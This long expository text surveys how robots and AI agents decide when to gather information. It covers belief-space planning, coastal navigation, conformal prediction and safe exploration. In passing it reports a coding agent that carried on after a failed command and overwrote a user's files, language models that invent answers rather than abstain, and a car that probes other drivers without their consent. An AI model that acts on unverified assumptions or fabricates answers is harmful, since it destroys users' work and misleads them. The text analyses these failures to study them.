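Platt and colleagues built a small example in which the best route to a goal starts by going the wrong way. A robot moves on a plane and has to reach the origin, but it doesn't know exactly where it is. Its position readings depend on how much light there is, and the light depends on the horizontal coordinate $x$. The variance of the noise is

$$w(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(5 - x)^2$$

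The readings are best at $x = 5$, and the goal at $x = 0$ is in the dark. The robot initially estimates that it is at (2, 2), with a variance of 5 in each direction, but it is actually at (2.5, 0).

A certainty-equivalent robot would move two units left and two units down. If it learned nothing useful on the way, it would stop at (0.5, −2), about two units from the goal, but would estimate that it was exactly at the goal.

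The belief-space planner predicts how each route would change the robot's uncertainty. To keep this manageable, it represents the belief as a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and assumes that every future reading will be the most likely one. The centre of the curve then moves exactly as the robot plans to move. If the variance before a reading is $\Sigma$, the variance $\Sigma'$ after it follows from

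$$\frac{1}{\Sigma'} = \frac{1}{\Sigma} + \frac{1}{w(x)}$$

At the goal, the noise variance is 12.5, so one reading reduces the robot's variance only from 5 to about 3.6. At $x = 4$ the noise variance is 0.5, and one reading reduces the robot's variance to about 0.45. The robot would need 25 readings at the goal to learn as much as from one at $x = 4$.

The trip is worthwhile because of how the robot's penalty is calculated. Each step adds half the robot's squared distance from the goal and half the square of its movement. The final step also adds 200 times the square of the remaining variance, which comes to 5,000 for a variance of 5 but only about 41 for a variance of 0.45. A step at $x = 5$ adds about 12.5, so the robot can spend some time there and still lower its total penalty.

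Platt and colleagues computed the plan in two ways. One method optimizes the whole trajectory and sends the robot to $x = 5$, keeps it there for a while, then brings it back to the goal. The other uses a linear approximation of how beliefs change and also sends the robot into the light, but overshoots to $x = 6$. When the robot carried out the first plan in simulation, its early moves reflected its mistaken starting estimate. It corrected the estimate as it moved into the light, then followed a nearly straight line to the goal.

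The robot takes the detour because $w$ depends on $x$, without any explicit instruction to seek light. If the noise were the same everywhere, acting on the best estimate would lose nothing, as in the case Bar-Shalom and Tse described. Platt and colleagues prove that their linear method would then choose the same actions as certainty equivalence.

The robot will not always receive the most likely reading, so it replans from its current belief when its estimate strays too far from the plan. Each of these deviations reduces the variance by at least a fixed amount, so large deviations eventually stop. Platt and colleagues use this to prove that the robot reaches its goal after a finite number of replans if its movements are exact, the planner always finds a route, and certain other conditions hold.

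Platt and colleagues note that methods like this, which plan for one expected future and replan after surprises, can't hedge against outcomes that are unlikely but very bad. Replanning doesn't help a robot that has already fallen down the stairs. In a follow-up, *Efficient planning in non-Gaussian belief spaces and its application to robot grasping*, Platt, Kaelbling and colleagues (2011) warn that representing beliefs as a bell curve can also cause large errors. If a robot is equally likely to be on the fourth or the seventh floor, for example, the curve would be centred between the fifth and the sixth.

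### Rewarding an agent for what it knows

The final penalty in the light-dark problem depends on the robot's belief. An ordinary POMDP has no place for such a term, because its rewards depend only on the state and the action. Araya-López and colleagues extend the model to allow a *belief-dependent reward*, written $\rho(b,a)$. A common choice is

$$\rho(b) = \log_2 |S| + \sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s)$$

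This is zero when all states are equally likely and highest when the agent is sure which state it is in. In the tiger problem, it would be 0 at the start, 0.39 after one sound, and 0.80 after two sounds from the same side.

In medical diagnosis, a designer can reward the correct final diagnosis, and the agent will choose useful tests without a separate reward for information. Araya-López and colleagues consider the objection that every well-defined problem should work this way, because information is always a means to something else. They reply that designers sometimes separate finding information from using it. The designer of a surveillance robot may not know what it will find or how anyone should respond, and so can't specify the later decisions that would make its observations valuable.

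The extra computation is moderate. If the reward curves upwards towards certainty, as this one does, the value of a belief does too, and planners can keep using the standard algorithms, which represent values by sets of straight-line functions. A reward made of ten straight pieces gives an exact planner ten times as many candidate functions to consider at each step. The formula above is a smooth curve, so the planner must approximate it with straight pieces, and using more pieces reduces the error.

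A reward that depends only on an agent's beliefs is as high when the agent becomes certain of something false as when it becomes certain of the truth.

### The next best view

A much cheaper method considers only the next observation. The agent goes through the available views, predicts how uncertain it would be after each, and chooses the one with the lowest expected entropy (the usual measure of uncertainty, which is zero when the agent is sure):

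$$a = \arg\min_a \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a,b)\,H(b^{a,o})$$

An agent can plan just one step ahead, choosing the action it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. Roboticists call this the *next best view*. In Hauskrecht's maze, this method would take at most 48 belief updates per decision, while planning five steps ahead would take hundreds of millions.

A greedy choice like this misses observations that are useful only in combination, such as the two sounds at the tiger's door. It also fails when the agent has to travel before it can learn anything. In a second experiment, Platt and colleagues simulated a robot arm that had to find a round puck with a laser pointing straight ahead from its hand. The arm's uncertainty about the puck did not fall until the laser was in front of it, so a rule that considered only the next small movement would give the arm no reason to start moving. The belief-space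 planner moved the arm in front of the puck and swept the laser up and down, although nobody had programmed it to scan. Each distance reading can reduce uncertainty in only one direction, so the plan alternated between directions.

Greedy information gathering also doesn't tell the agent when to stop. In the light-dark problem, a robot that acted only to reduce its uncertainty would go into the light and stay there. Designers therefore have to add a term for the task to the robot's objective and decide how much weight to give it.

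### Coastal navigation

In *Coastal Navigation*, Roy, Burgard and colleagues (1998) used a form of planning under uncertainty that needs little computation. They applied it to Minerva, a robot that gave tours at the National Museum of American History in Washington. Minerva found its position by comparing laser readings with a map, which is hard in the middle of a large, crowded hall because the walls may be out of range and visitors block the beams. The planner therefore favored routes near walls and other features the robot could recognize, much as a ship without satellite navigation stays close to the coast so that its crew can see landmarks.

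Before the tours, a program calculated the robot's expected uncertainty after a laser scan at each point on the map. It gave less weight to long beams because a visitor is more likely to be standing in their path. The route planner then minimized the sum of this uncertainty and the usual penalty for travel. Computing the uncertainty map took three hours on a 266 MHz computer, but the program had to do it only once. Planning a typical route then took less than a tenth of a second.

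Minerva used the method for two weeks, covering 44 kilometres among about 50,000 visitors. In one comparison, with the laser limited to 3 metres, the coastal route was 26 percent longer than the conventional one (109.8 metres against 87.0), but the robot's average entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, was lower (3.3 against 4.4). Roy and colleagues don't report how often the robot got lost, which would matter more to a museum. The advantage also depends on the sensor's range. At 50 metres, the robot could locate itself almost anywhere, and the conventional route was just as good.

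When the robot used a camera pointed at the ceiling, the same planner steered it under the lights instead of along the walls.

The 1998 planner could avoid places where the robot would become lost, but it could not plan to recover from being lost, because it treated uncertainty only as a penalty on a route. In *Coastal Navigation with Mobile Robots*, Roy and Thrun removed this limit by treating entropy as an extra dimension of the robot's state, alongside its position and direction. The planner could then send the robot on a detour to an obstacle to find its position again before continuing to the goal. The improvement was greatest when the sensor range was shortest. Like the light-dark planner, the method assumes that the robot's belief is a single bell curve, but Roy and Thrun acknowledge that moving robots quite commonly have beliefs with several peaks.

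### Probing other drivers

Unlike a wall, a person reacts when a robot approaches, and Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) used such reactions as observations in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*. Their autonomous car cannot directly observe whether another driver is paying attention, but it can edge towards that driver's lane and watch the response. An attentive driver slows down or speeds up to avoid the car, while a distracted one carries on.

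Sadigh and colleagues treated the full POMDP as too hard to solve and rewarded the car directly for reducing its uncertainty:

$$r = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

The first two terms give the drop in entropy about the driver. The last covers the ordinary task, including avoiding collisions, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researchers chose by experiment. The car predicts reactions by modeling each driver as maximizing their own reward. The researchers estimated this reward from recorded driving and reduced the weight on avoiding collisions to model a distracted driver. At every step, the car plans a short sequence of movements to prompt the reactions that it predicts would best separate the two types of driver.

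The plans included edging into the other driver's lane on a highway, braking in front of them, and inching into an intersection. Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They paid attention to the road in half of the conditions and played a phone game in the other half. Averaged over the probing car and a passive car that only watched, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car's estimates were higher than the passive car's for attentive drivers and lower for distracted ones, so they were more accurate in both cases.

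The car imposes a risk on a stranger who hasn't agreed to the test and may gain nothing from it. The risk is greatest when the other driver is distracted, which is the case the test is meant to detect. Braking is a nuisance to an attentive driver but can cause a crash if the driver is looking at a phone. The entropy terms treat the two answers alike, so only the weight on $r_{\text{goal}}$ protects the distracted driver. This worked to some extent in the simulator. When the driver was distracted, the car moved back to its own lane, braked less, or backed out of the intersection, but only after it had started the probe.

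Human drivers often inch forward at four-way stops, and a car that never does so may wait a long time. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a journal version of this work, describes the traditional approach, which treats other cars as moving obstacles, as physically safe but defensive and opaque. These are fair reasons for a small probe when the car needs to merge and the other driver's reaction would settle whether it can, but not for a probe whose result would make no difference to what the car does. A reward for information gain does not distinguish between the two. Sadigh and colleagues write that estimating the driver's state is not the end goal. They had not tested whether people would accept being probed, and they note that a defensive driver may become more aggressive in response, so the probe may change the state it is meant to measure.

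### Looking for the uncertainty that affects safety

Agents can avoid some pointless looking if their planners count only uncertainty about whether something will go wrong. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and needs 15 metres to stop, 5 before the brakes act and 10 while braking. A parked van hides everything more than 8 metres ahead, so the car must slow to about 6.8 metres per second to be able to stop within the road it can see. If moving slightly to the side extends the view to 15 metres, the car can keep its speed, and the view is worth the time saved. The view is worth nothing if the car is about to turn off before it reaches the van.

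In *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Udupa and Fu (2026) built this idea into a safety monitor. In their simulation, a robot carries a chemical between two laboratories through a pedestrian area, which they represent as 45 connected points. Obstacles wander at random. The robot fails if it hits one or visits the laboratories in the wrong order. A separate monitor must predict whether the robot will fail within the next $k$ steps, but it can query only one of ten sensors at a time. Each sensor covers a few points and misses what is there 15 percent of the time. The monitor is penalized for using a sensor, and penalized more for switching to another.

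The monitor is a neural network that chooses the next query from its past observations. Udupa and Fu trained it to minimize the entropy of one yes-or-no question, whether a failure is coming, plus a penalty for using the sensors. Uncertainty about the robot's exact position counts only if it affects that answer. They compared the monitor with one that queried sensors at random and with one that always knew the true state. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, where lower is better:

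| Steps ahead | Random queries | Trained monitor | True state known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 |
| 15 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 |

The trained monitor's error was 69 percent lower than that of random querying one step ahead and 31 percent lower 15 steps ahead, and its total penalty for sensor queries was also lower. When each query carried a heavier penalty, the monitor still had a lower error than random querying, with a total query penalty about 73 percent lower. But random querying is a weak baseline. Udupa and Fu did not test a monitor trained to locate the robot and the obstacles as precisely as possible, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from training for safety.

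Current robot policies that follow spoken or written instructions do much less of this. According to *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, the typical design is a large model that turns images and instructions directly into movements, without active perception or any way to diagnose its own errors during a task. The survey argues that making these models larger will not be enough. Udupa and Fu's monitor suggests that the training objective may be a large part of the problem. The monitor is also a neural network and does not explicitly search through future beliefs when it runs, but it learned to choose useful observations because its training penalized uncertainty about failure.

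According to the survey, the decision to stop also depends on how quickly a person can help. On its scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, a level 3 robot can call on someone who must step in within a set time. At level 4, nobody is on site, and people deal with exceptions later. A level 4 robot therefore has to recognize that it needs to stop while it can still reach a safe place to wait, which may mean deciding before it starts to cross the road.

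## How can an agent tell that its inputs are unreliable?

Every planner that calculates the value of looking starts from the agent's own probabilities, so an overconfident agent looks too little. Suppose the delivery robot gains 10 by crossing a clear road, loses 100 by driving in front of a car, and gets 0 by staying at the kerb. Wiping the lens takes time worth 2 and would show for certain whether the road is clear. Here is the same choice for a robot that is 99 percent confident that the road is clear and for one that is 70 percent confident:

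| | 99% confident | 70% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Cross now | 8.9 | −23 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |
| See the road, then decide | 9.9 | 7 |
| Value of seeing the road | 1 | 7 |

The robot that is 99 percent confident the road is clear crosses without wiping, while the robot that is 70 percent confident wipes first. If roads that look like this through mud are in fact clear only 70 percent of the time, crossing without wiping has an expected value of −23, while wiping first has an expected value of 7 − 2 = 5. A small error is enough to make the robot choose wrongly, because wiping stops being worthwhile once its confidence passes 98 percent.

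*Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated robot is 99 percent confident that each of a hundred roads is clear, about one of them will have a car on it. A robot can be well calibrated on clean pictures but badly calibrated on muddy ones, so it needs some sign that its pictures have changed from clean to muddy.

### Doubt that looking can remove

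Uncertainty is *epistemic* if more evidence could remove it. For example, if a coin under a cup has a probability of one half of showing heads, an agent can lift the cup to find out. A coin that someone is about to toss has the same probability of landing heads, but that uncertainty is due to irreducible chance, at least for an agent that cannot measure the thrower's hand.

The robot faces both kinds of uncertainty. Mud on the lens may be hiding a car, and cleaning the lens would reveal it. A driver two streets away may also turn into this road in the next ten seconds. The robot can't find that out by watching the road, but it can allow for it by leaving a wider margin. An estimate that the road is 70 percent likely to be clear could reflect either situation, so a low probability is a poor trigger for looking unless the agent knows the source of its uncertainty.

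The problem is worse when the agent's model leaves out the situation it faces, as with the baby goat that stopped the robot in Los Angeles. Suppose a robot's model contains only two states, "car" and "clear road", which start out equally likely. Under this model, a close-up of a goat has a probability of one in a billion if there is a car and one in a million if the road is clear. Bayes' rule compares these probabilities, so the robot becomes 99.9 percent sure that the road is clear, and more pictures of the goat would make it even surer.

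The denominator of Bayes' rule is the total probability of the observation under the agent's model. An agent that keeps this number after updating can treat a very low value as evidence that none of the states in its model fits the observation. It can then call a person, who may recognize what the agent observed.

### Disagreement among models

One way to separate epistemic doubt from chance is to train several models for the same job, each from a different random start or on a different sample of the data. They tend to agree where the data were plentiful and to diverge where the data were thin. If $M$ models give predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ with average $\bar p$, and $H$ is entropy, a common measure of the epistemic part is

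$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i)$$

Suppose two models each give a 50 percent chance that the road is clear. Their average has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each prediction, so the difference is zero, and under both models the outcome is a matter of chance. If one model gives 99 percent and the other 1 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the difference is 0.92 bits. At least one model is badly wrong, and another look may show which.

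Models with similar training can also make the same mistakes. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) tested whether repeated answers from a single language model could show how uncertain it was about a robot's next action. The model answered each question 20 times, with a different random selection of worked examples in the prompt each time, and the share of runs that picked an action was taken as its probability. This performed well at some settings, but in some scenarios none of the 20 runs picked the correct action, so the method gave it a probability of zero. It also took 20 times as much computation.

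### Unfamiliar inputs

An agent can also check whether an input resembles the ones it learned from. In 2017, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple baseline that flags an input when the classifier's highest probability is low. It needs no extra training, but it relies on the classifier's confidence, which may itself be unreliable. Other detectors measure how far the input lies from the training examples instead of using the classifier's output, often by comparing the network's internal representations of the images.

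Bad inputs are usually rare, so most alarms are false. If one picture in 1,000 is degraded, and a detector catches 95 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of good pictures, only about 9 percent of its alarms are real. A delivery robot that stopped for a minute at every alarm would make very few deliveries. Taking another picture instead delays it by only a fraction of a second, so it can use a much more sensitive detector. This is one of the better practical arguments for looking again before falling back.

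Unfamiliar inputs can still be reliable, however. An agent's first snowfall can produce accurate pictures that look like nothing in its training data. Unreliable inputs that look familiar are more dangerous. If a camera freezes and keeps sending an image from ten seconds ago, the image looks normal, and comparing it with the training data won't reveal that it is stale.

### Cross-checks

A second source of information can help detect the frozen camera. Suppose the wheel sensors show that the robot moved 2.0 metres while the camera images imply 1.1, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1. The difference should have a standard error of about 0.14, so a gap of 0.9 is more than six times what noise would typically produce. The robot can conclude that something is wrong, but it needs a third source, or a small test such as braking, to tell whether the wheels are slipping or the camera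 has failed.

Agreement between sources is weaker evidence that they are reliable if they share a weakness. For example, two cameras in the same fog can miss the same car. Li and colleagues note that systems combine types of sensor because different types stay reliable in different conditions. They also distinguish systems that always merge the same measurements from systems that choose which measurement to add based on what is missing. A better model of the images can't replace this choice, because it can't fully make up for evidence the system never collected.

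A program can do a simple cross-check by reading back what it has just written. Ars Technica reported in July 2025 on a user who had asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move files into a new folder. According to the user's analysis on GitHub, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can instead rename the file to the folder's intended name. Each file therefore overwrote the one before, and the user lost nearly all of them. Listing the directory before the first move would have shown that the folder was missing, without changing anything on the disk.

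A much more serious failure happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Cruise told the US road-safety regulator in a recall report the following month that its software had classified the crash as a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull out of traffic, and dragged her forward about 20 feet.

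A fallback can need its own check, especially when it involves moving. The Cruise car was designed to pull over after a crash because staying in its lane could cause another one, but pulling over was safe only if the software had correctly identified what the car had hit. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs had been visible to one of the car's cameras throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a crash like this one.

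### Conformal prediction, worked through on KnowNo

All these triggers need a threshold, and a badly chosen one makes the agent ask constantly or hardly ever. *Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from examples with known answers. Ren and colleagues used it to build KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a person for help.

Someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next actions, and KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which action is correct. Its probabilities for the five answer letters serve as confidence scores, which don't have to be calibrated.

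Before deploying the robot, the researchers collect 400 example scenarios and label the correct action in each. If the model gave the correct action a confidence of $f$, the scenario's score is $1 - f$, so a high score means the model did badly. They sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a target of 85 percent, the simplest version of the method takes the 341st score, because 0.85 × 401 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341.

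Suppose that score is 0.90, which means the model gave the correct action a confidence of at least 0.10 in 341 of the 400 scenarios. In a new scenario, KnowNo keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.10. If the plastic bowl has a confidence of 0.55 and the metal one 0.38, both stay in the set, and the robot asks which one the person meant. If the confidences are 0.93 and 0.04, only the plastic bowl stays, and the robot goes ahead without asking.

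The proof relies on symmetry. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 400, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 341/401 chance, just over 85 percent, of falling among the lowest 341, in which case the set contains the correct action. This holds even if the model's confidence is meaningless, although the sets would then be larger and the robot would ask more often.

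This 85 percent is an average over all possible sets of 400 scenarios, and an unlucky set could give less. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter threshold, aiming for about 89 percent with 400 scenarios, so that they can be 99 percent sure of reaching 85 percent with the set they have. For tasks with several steps, they score the whole sequence by the correct step with the lowest confidence, which extends the guarantee to the complete task.

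In a real kitchen, the robot completed 51 percent of its tasks without help and 76 percent with KnowNo, which asked for help in 67 percent of trials. A simpler rule, which adds actions, most likely first, until their total confidence passes a fixed level, completed 75 percent but asked in 81 percent. With GPT-3.5, a weaker model that favoured certain letters regardless of their content, KnowNo still chose correct plans at the target rate, but asked 86 percent of the time.

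### What the guarantee leaves out

In the kitchen, 87 percent of KnowNo's plans were correct, which met the target of 85 percent. The robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks because its arm could not always carry out the plan, and the guarantee assumes that it can. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and, more importantly here, that the text given to the language model describes the surroundings accurately. KnowNo is good at detecting ambiguous instructions but cannot detect errors in that text. If a smeared camera causes the text to describe the metal bowl as plastic, KnowNo may keep only one action and put the bowl in the microwave without asking.

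The guarantee is also an average over scenarios. If metal bowls appear in 5 percent of them, a robot could get every one wrong and still reach 85 percent overall. KnowNo does not account for the consequences of errors, so a mix-up between two plates counts the same as a mistake that starts a fire. An action with a confidence of 0.05 drops out of the set even if it is the only safe one.

The assumption most likely to fail is that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Suppose 90 percent of the calibration examples come from tidy kitchens, where the set contains the right action 90 percent of the time, and 10 percent come from messy ones, where the set contains it only 40 percent of the time. Overall, the set contains the right action 85 percent of the time. If the robot then moves to a building where half the kitchens are messy, that rate falls to 65 percent,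 and the method does not detect the drop.

Much of the later work tries to repair this. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) adds a classifier that estimates which group a new case belongs to, and proves that the target still holds if the classifier meets certain accuracy conditions. On synthetic data, the adapted method restored coverage in cases where the standard method fell short. In a test of detecting language models' false statements, both methods came close to the target on average, but the standard method's coverage varied more across mixes of cases. With the adapted method, the robot still depends on a second model to recognize a messy kitchen reliably.

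*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses questions from a different subject area than the calibration data. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) addresses changes to the model itself, such as a supplier's update, after which the 400 examples describe a model that is no longer in use. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) combines certified abstention with continued adaptation. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to information gathering because it applies conformal prediction to a language model's choice of what to ask next.

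### How often language models guess

If a language model guesses when it doesn't know something, nothing prompts it to look the answer up. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, tests for such guessing with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model answers wrongly, answers partially or declines to answer.

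Rates differ widely among leading models. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The results table for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, lists 4 percent for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

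Knowing more doesn't make a model guess less. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a guessing rate of only 8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy in the table, at 79 percent, and the best net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable answers about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. Those are 12 of the 21 percent it fails to get right, which makes its guessing rate about 57 percent. Fable seldom gives a wrong answer, but when it lacks the right one, it is more likely to make one up than to leave the question open.

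Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that the way most tests are scored encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent.

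The habit can change quickly. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the 51 percent isn't comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59 percent.

### Finding out what is missing

An agent carrying out a task has to find the gaps in its information itself, which is harder than declining a trivia question. In *IdeaAmbig*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 163 real cases in which people implementing a research method ran into a missing, ambiguous or contradictory detail. They gave a model the incomplete description and scored whether it proposed a question, or a check of the code or data, that would resolve the problem.

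GPT-5.6-Sol scored 13.6 out of 100, and 80.6 when Ma and colleagues told it what was missing. It could usually write a good question but rarely found the right thing to ask about on its own.

In another test, the model classified descriptions by whether they were complete enough to implement. It accepted 31 percent of the incomplete ones and rejected 34 percent of the complete ones, so making it reject more descriptions would have added needless questions as well as useful ones. Having the model list more candidate gaps made the list more likely to include the right one, but did not help the model identify it.

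The low score may come partly from the design, because each description has one official gap and a sensible question about anything else gets no credit. But reviewers judged that 94.5 percent of the original gaps were valid, unique and the main obstacle, so the design explains only a small part of the score. A bigger reservation is that OpenAI has since released models that guess much less than GPT-5.6-Sol on factual questions, and Ma and colleagues did not test whether those models also find gaps better.

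Researchers tested what happens when a model doesn't notice that its instructions are incomplete and writes the program anyway. In 20 cases with one important detail removed, 70 percent of the programs ran, but only 30 percent implemented the intended method. With the detail restored, 95 percent ran and 90 percent implemented it. An agent that checked its instructions only after an error message would have missed many of these mistakes, because the programs ran normally.

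## How can an agent explore without making a fatal mistake?

An agent that doesn't know what an action does can sometimes find out only by taking it, and the action may be irreversible. A delivery robot that has never driven down a flight of steps would learn a lot from trying, but the attempt might damage it beyond repair.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes the starkest case, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has seen nothing that tells it which is which. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that knew which action led to Heaven would collect 1,000, while one that had to guess would average 500. Knowing the answer is therefore worth 500, but the agent can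 learn it only by taking one of the actions, and by then it is too late to use, as it was for the landowner in the quasi-option value example.

### Assuming that every mistake is reversible

Much of learning theory avoids the problem of fatal mistakes by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that some policy can take the agent from any state to any other. In such an environment, as Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) put it informally in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually." Trying everything is then a sensible way to learn, because a thousand bad steps at the start hardly matter over ten million. The R-MAX algorithm, for example, gives a bonus equal to the maximum possible reward to any action the agent has little experience with, which draws the agent towards whatever is least familiar.

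Other theories assume that the agent returns to its starting point after each attempt, or that it can lose only a limited amount in one step. Some measure the agent's success only by how well it does from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has entered Hell succeeds by this standard, because no other action would earn it more from there.

Most physical systems aren't ergodic, so an agent can make mistakes it can't undo. A robot helicopter, for example, can't recover on its own from a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel give the everyday example of a skier who avoids slopes that lead into a valley without a lift.

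### The curiosity theorem

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, worked out what happens to some very ambitious learners without the ergodicity assumption. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The value $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the future reward that the agent can expect in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ if it follows policy $\pi$. Later rewards count for less, and the total is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $V^*_\nu$ is the value of the best policy. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, with probability 1,

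$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\big] = 0$$

in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time shrinks to zero.

This goal is modest in one way. $V^*$ is the best the agent can do from its present position, so an agent stuck in a trap meets the definition easily. The goal is still difficult because the agent must succeed in every computable environment.

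The theorem also requires the *No Heaven* assumption that no sequence of actions in the true environment brings the agent's value close to 1. The agent may sometimes receive the maximum reward, but it can't get nearly the maximum forever.

Suppose the agent has pulled a lever nine times, with poor results. Some computable environment matches the real one exactly until the tenth pull and then gives the maximum reward forever, and the agent's observations can't rule it out. If the agent never pulls the lever again, it would do the same in that environment and always fall short of the reward that one more pull would bring. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to pull a tenth time. The same argument applies to the eleventh pull and to every later one.

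Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma. If a recognizable situation keeps coming up, the agent will carry out every computable plan of finite length from that situation infinitely often.

Some of those plans are dangerous. If each attempt has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, the agent survives $n$ attempts with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, this bound is about 37 percent after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.005 percent after 10,000. With unlimited attempts, the agent destroys itself with probability 1.

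The agent can escape destruction only if it loses access to every plan that would destroy it. Cohen and colleagues call the agent *incapacitated* in that case, because an advanced agent with no means of destroying itself has lost many ordinary abilities. They note that even a pen gives a person the means. The theorem holds for any event, so the agent would also eventually kill a bystander unless it became unable to.

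### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not establish when the disaster will happen, and it applies only to asymptotically optimal agents, which are certain to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment. An agent with a weaker aim can stop exploring. The standard example is AIXI, an idealized agent that is not asymptotically optimal. It starts with a prior probability for every computable environment and maximizes its expected reward.

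Cohen and colleagues show how a simplified version of AIXI stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. At the start, the agent assigns a 50 percent probability to the second action always giving 0 and a 25 percent probability to it already giving 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start and then using whichever action is better is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action always gives 0 rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent takes the first action forever.

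If the second action would have started giving rewards at step 150, the agent never finds out because it has stopped. That is often a reasonable tradeoff. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though not knowing bothered him.

The theorem also doesn't apply if the agent has good reason to rule out some environments in advance, or if someone else explores on its behalf.

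### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel let an agent explore only while it can probably return to its starting point. They suppose that someone may recall the agent at a random time, and they call a policy *δ-safe* if the agent could then return with probability at least $\delta$. A helicopter that follows a 0.98-safe policy will be able to land safely at least 98 percent of the time when its owner ends the experiment.

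This definition depends on what the agent knows about the route back. Suppose a room has two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A way home certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50 percent chance of taking it.

Planning with averages can hide this kind of danger. Suppose a gate on the way home is equally likely to be always open or always locked. An agent that averages the two cases treats each attempt to open the gate as an independent 50 percent chance, so it calculates a 99.9 percent chance of getting through within ten attempts. The true chance is 50 percent, because a locked gate stays locked. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a related result for planners that use a neural network to predict the future. A network trained to minimize squared error tends to predict the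 average of the possible futures, and a planner given only this average cannot avoid an irreversible outcome.

Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel replace $\delta$-safety with a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Their algorithm first finds the best policy for returning home from each state, with a penalty for uncertainty about where each move leads. It then finds the most informative exploration policy that keeps the estimated chance of return above $\delta$. The agent takes one step, updates its beliefs and plans again.

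They tested this on a simulated rover exploring a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, using height data from a satellite. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. The table gives the reduction in the map's entropy after 15,000 steps:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
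| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

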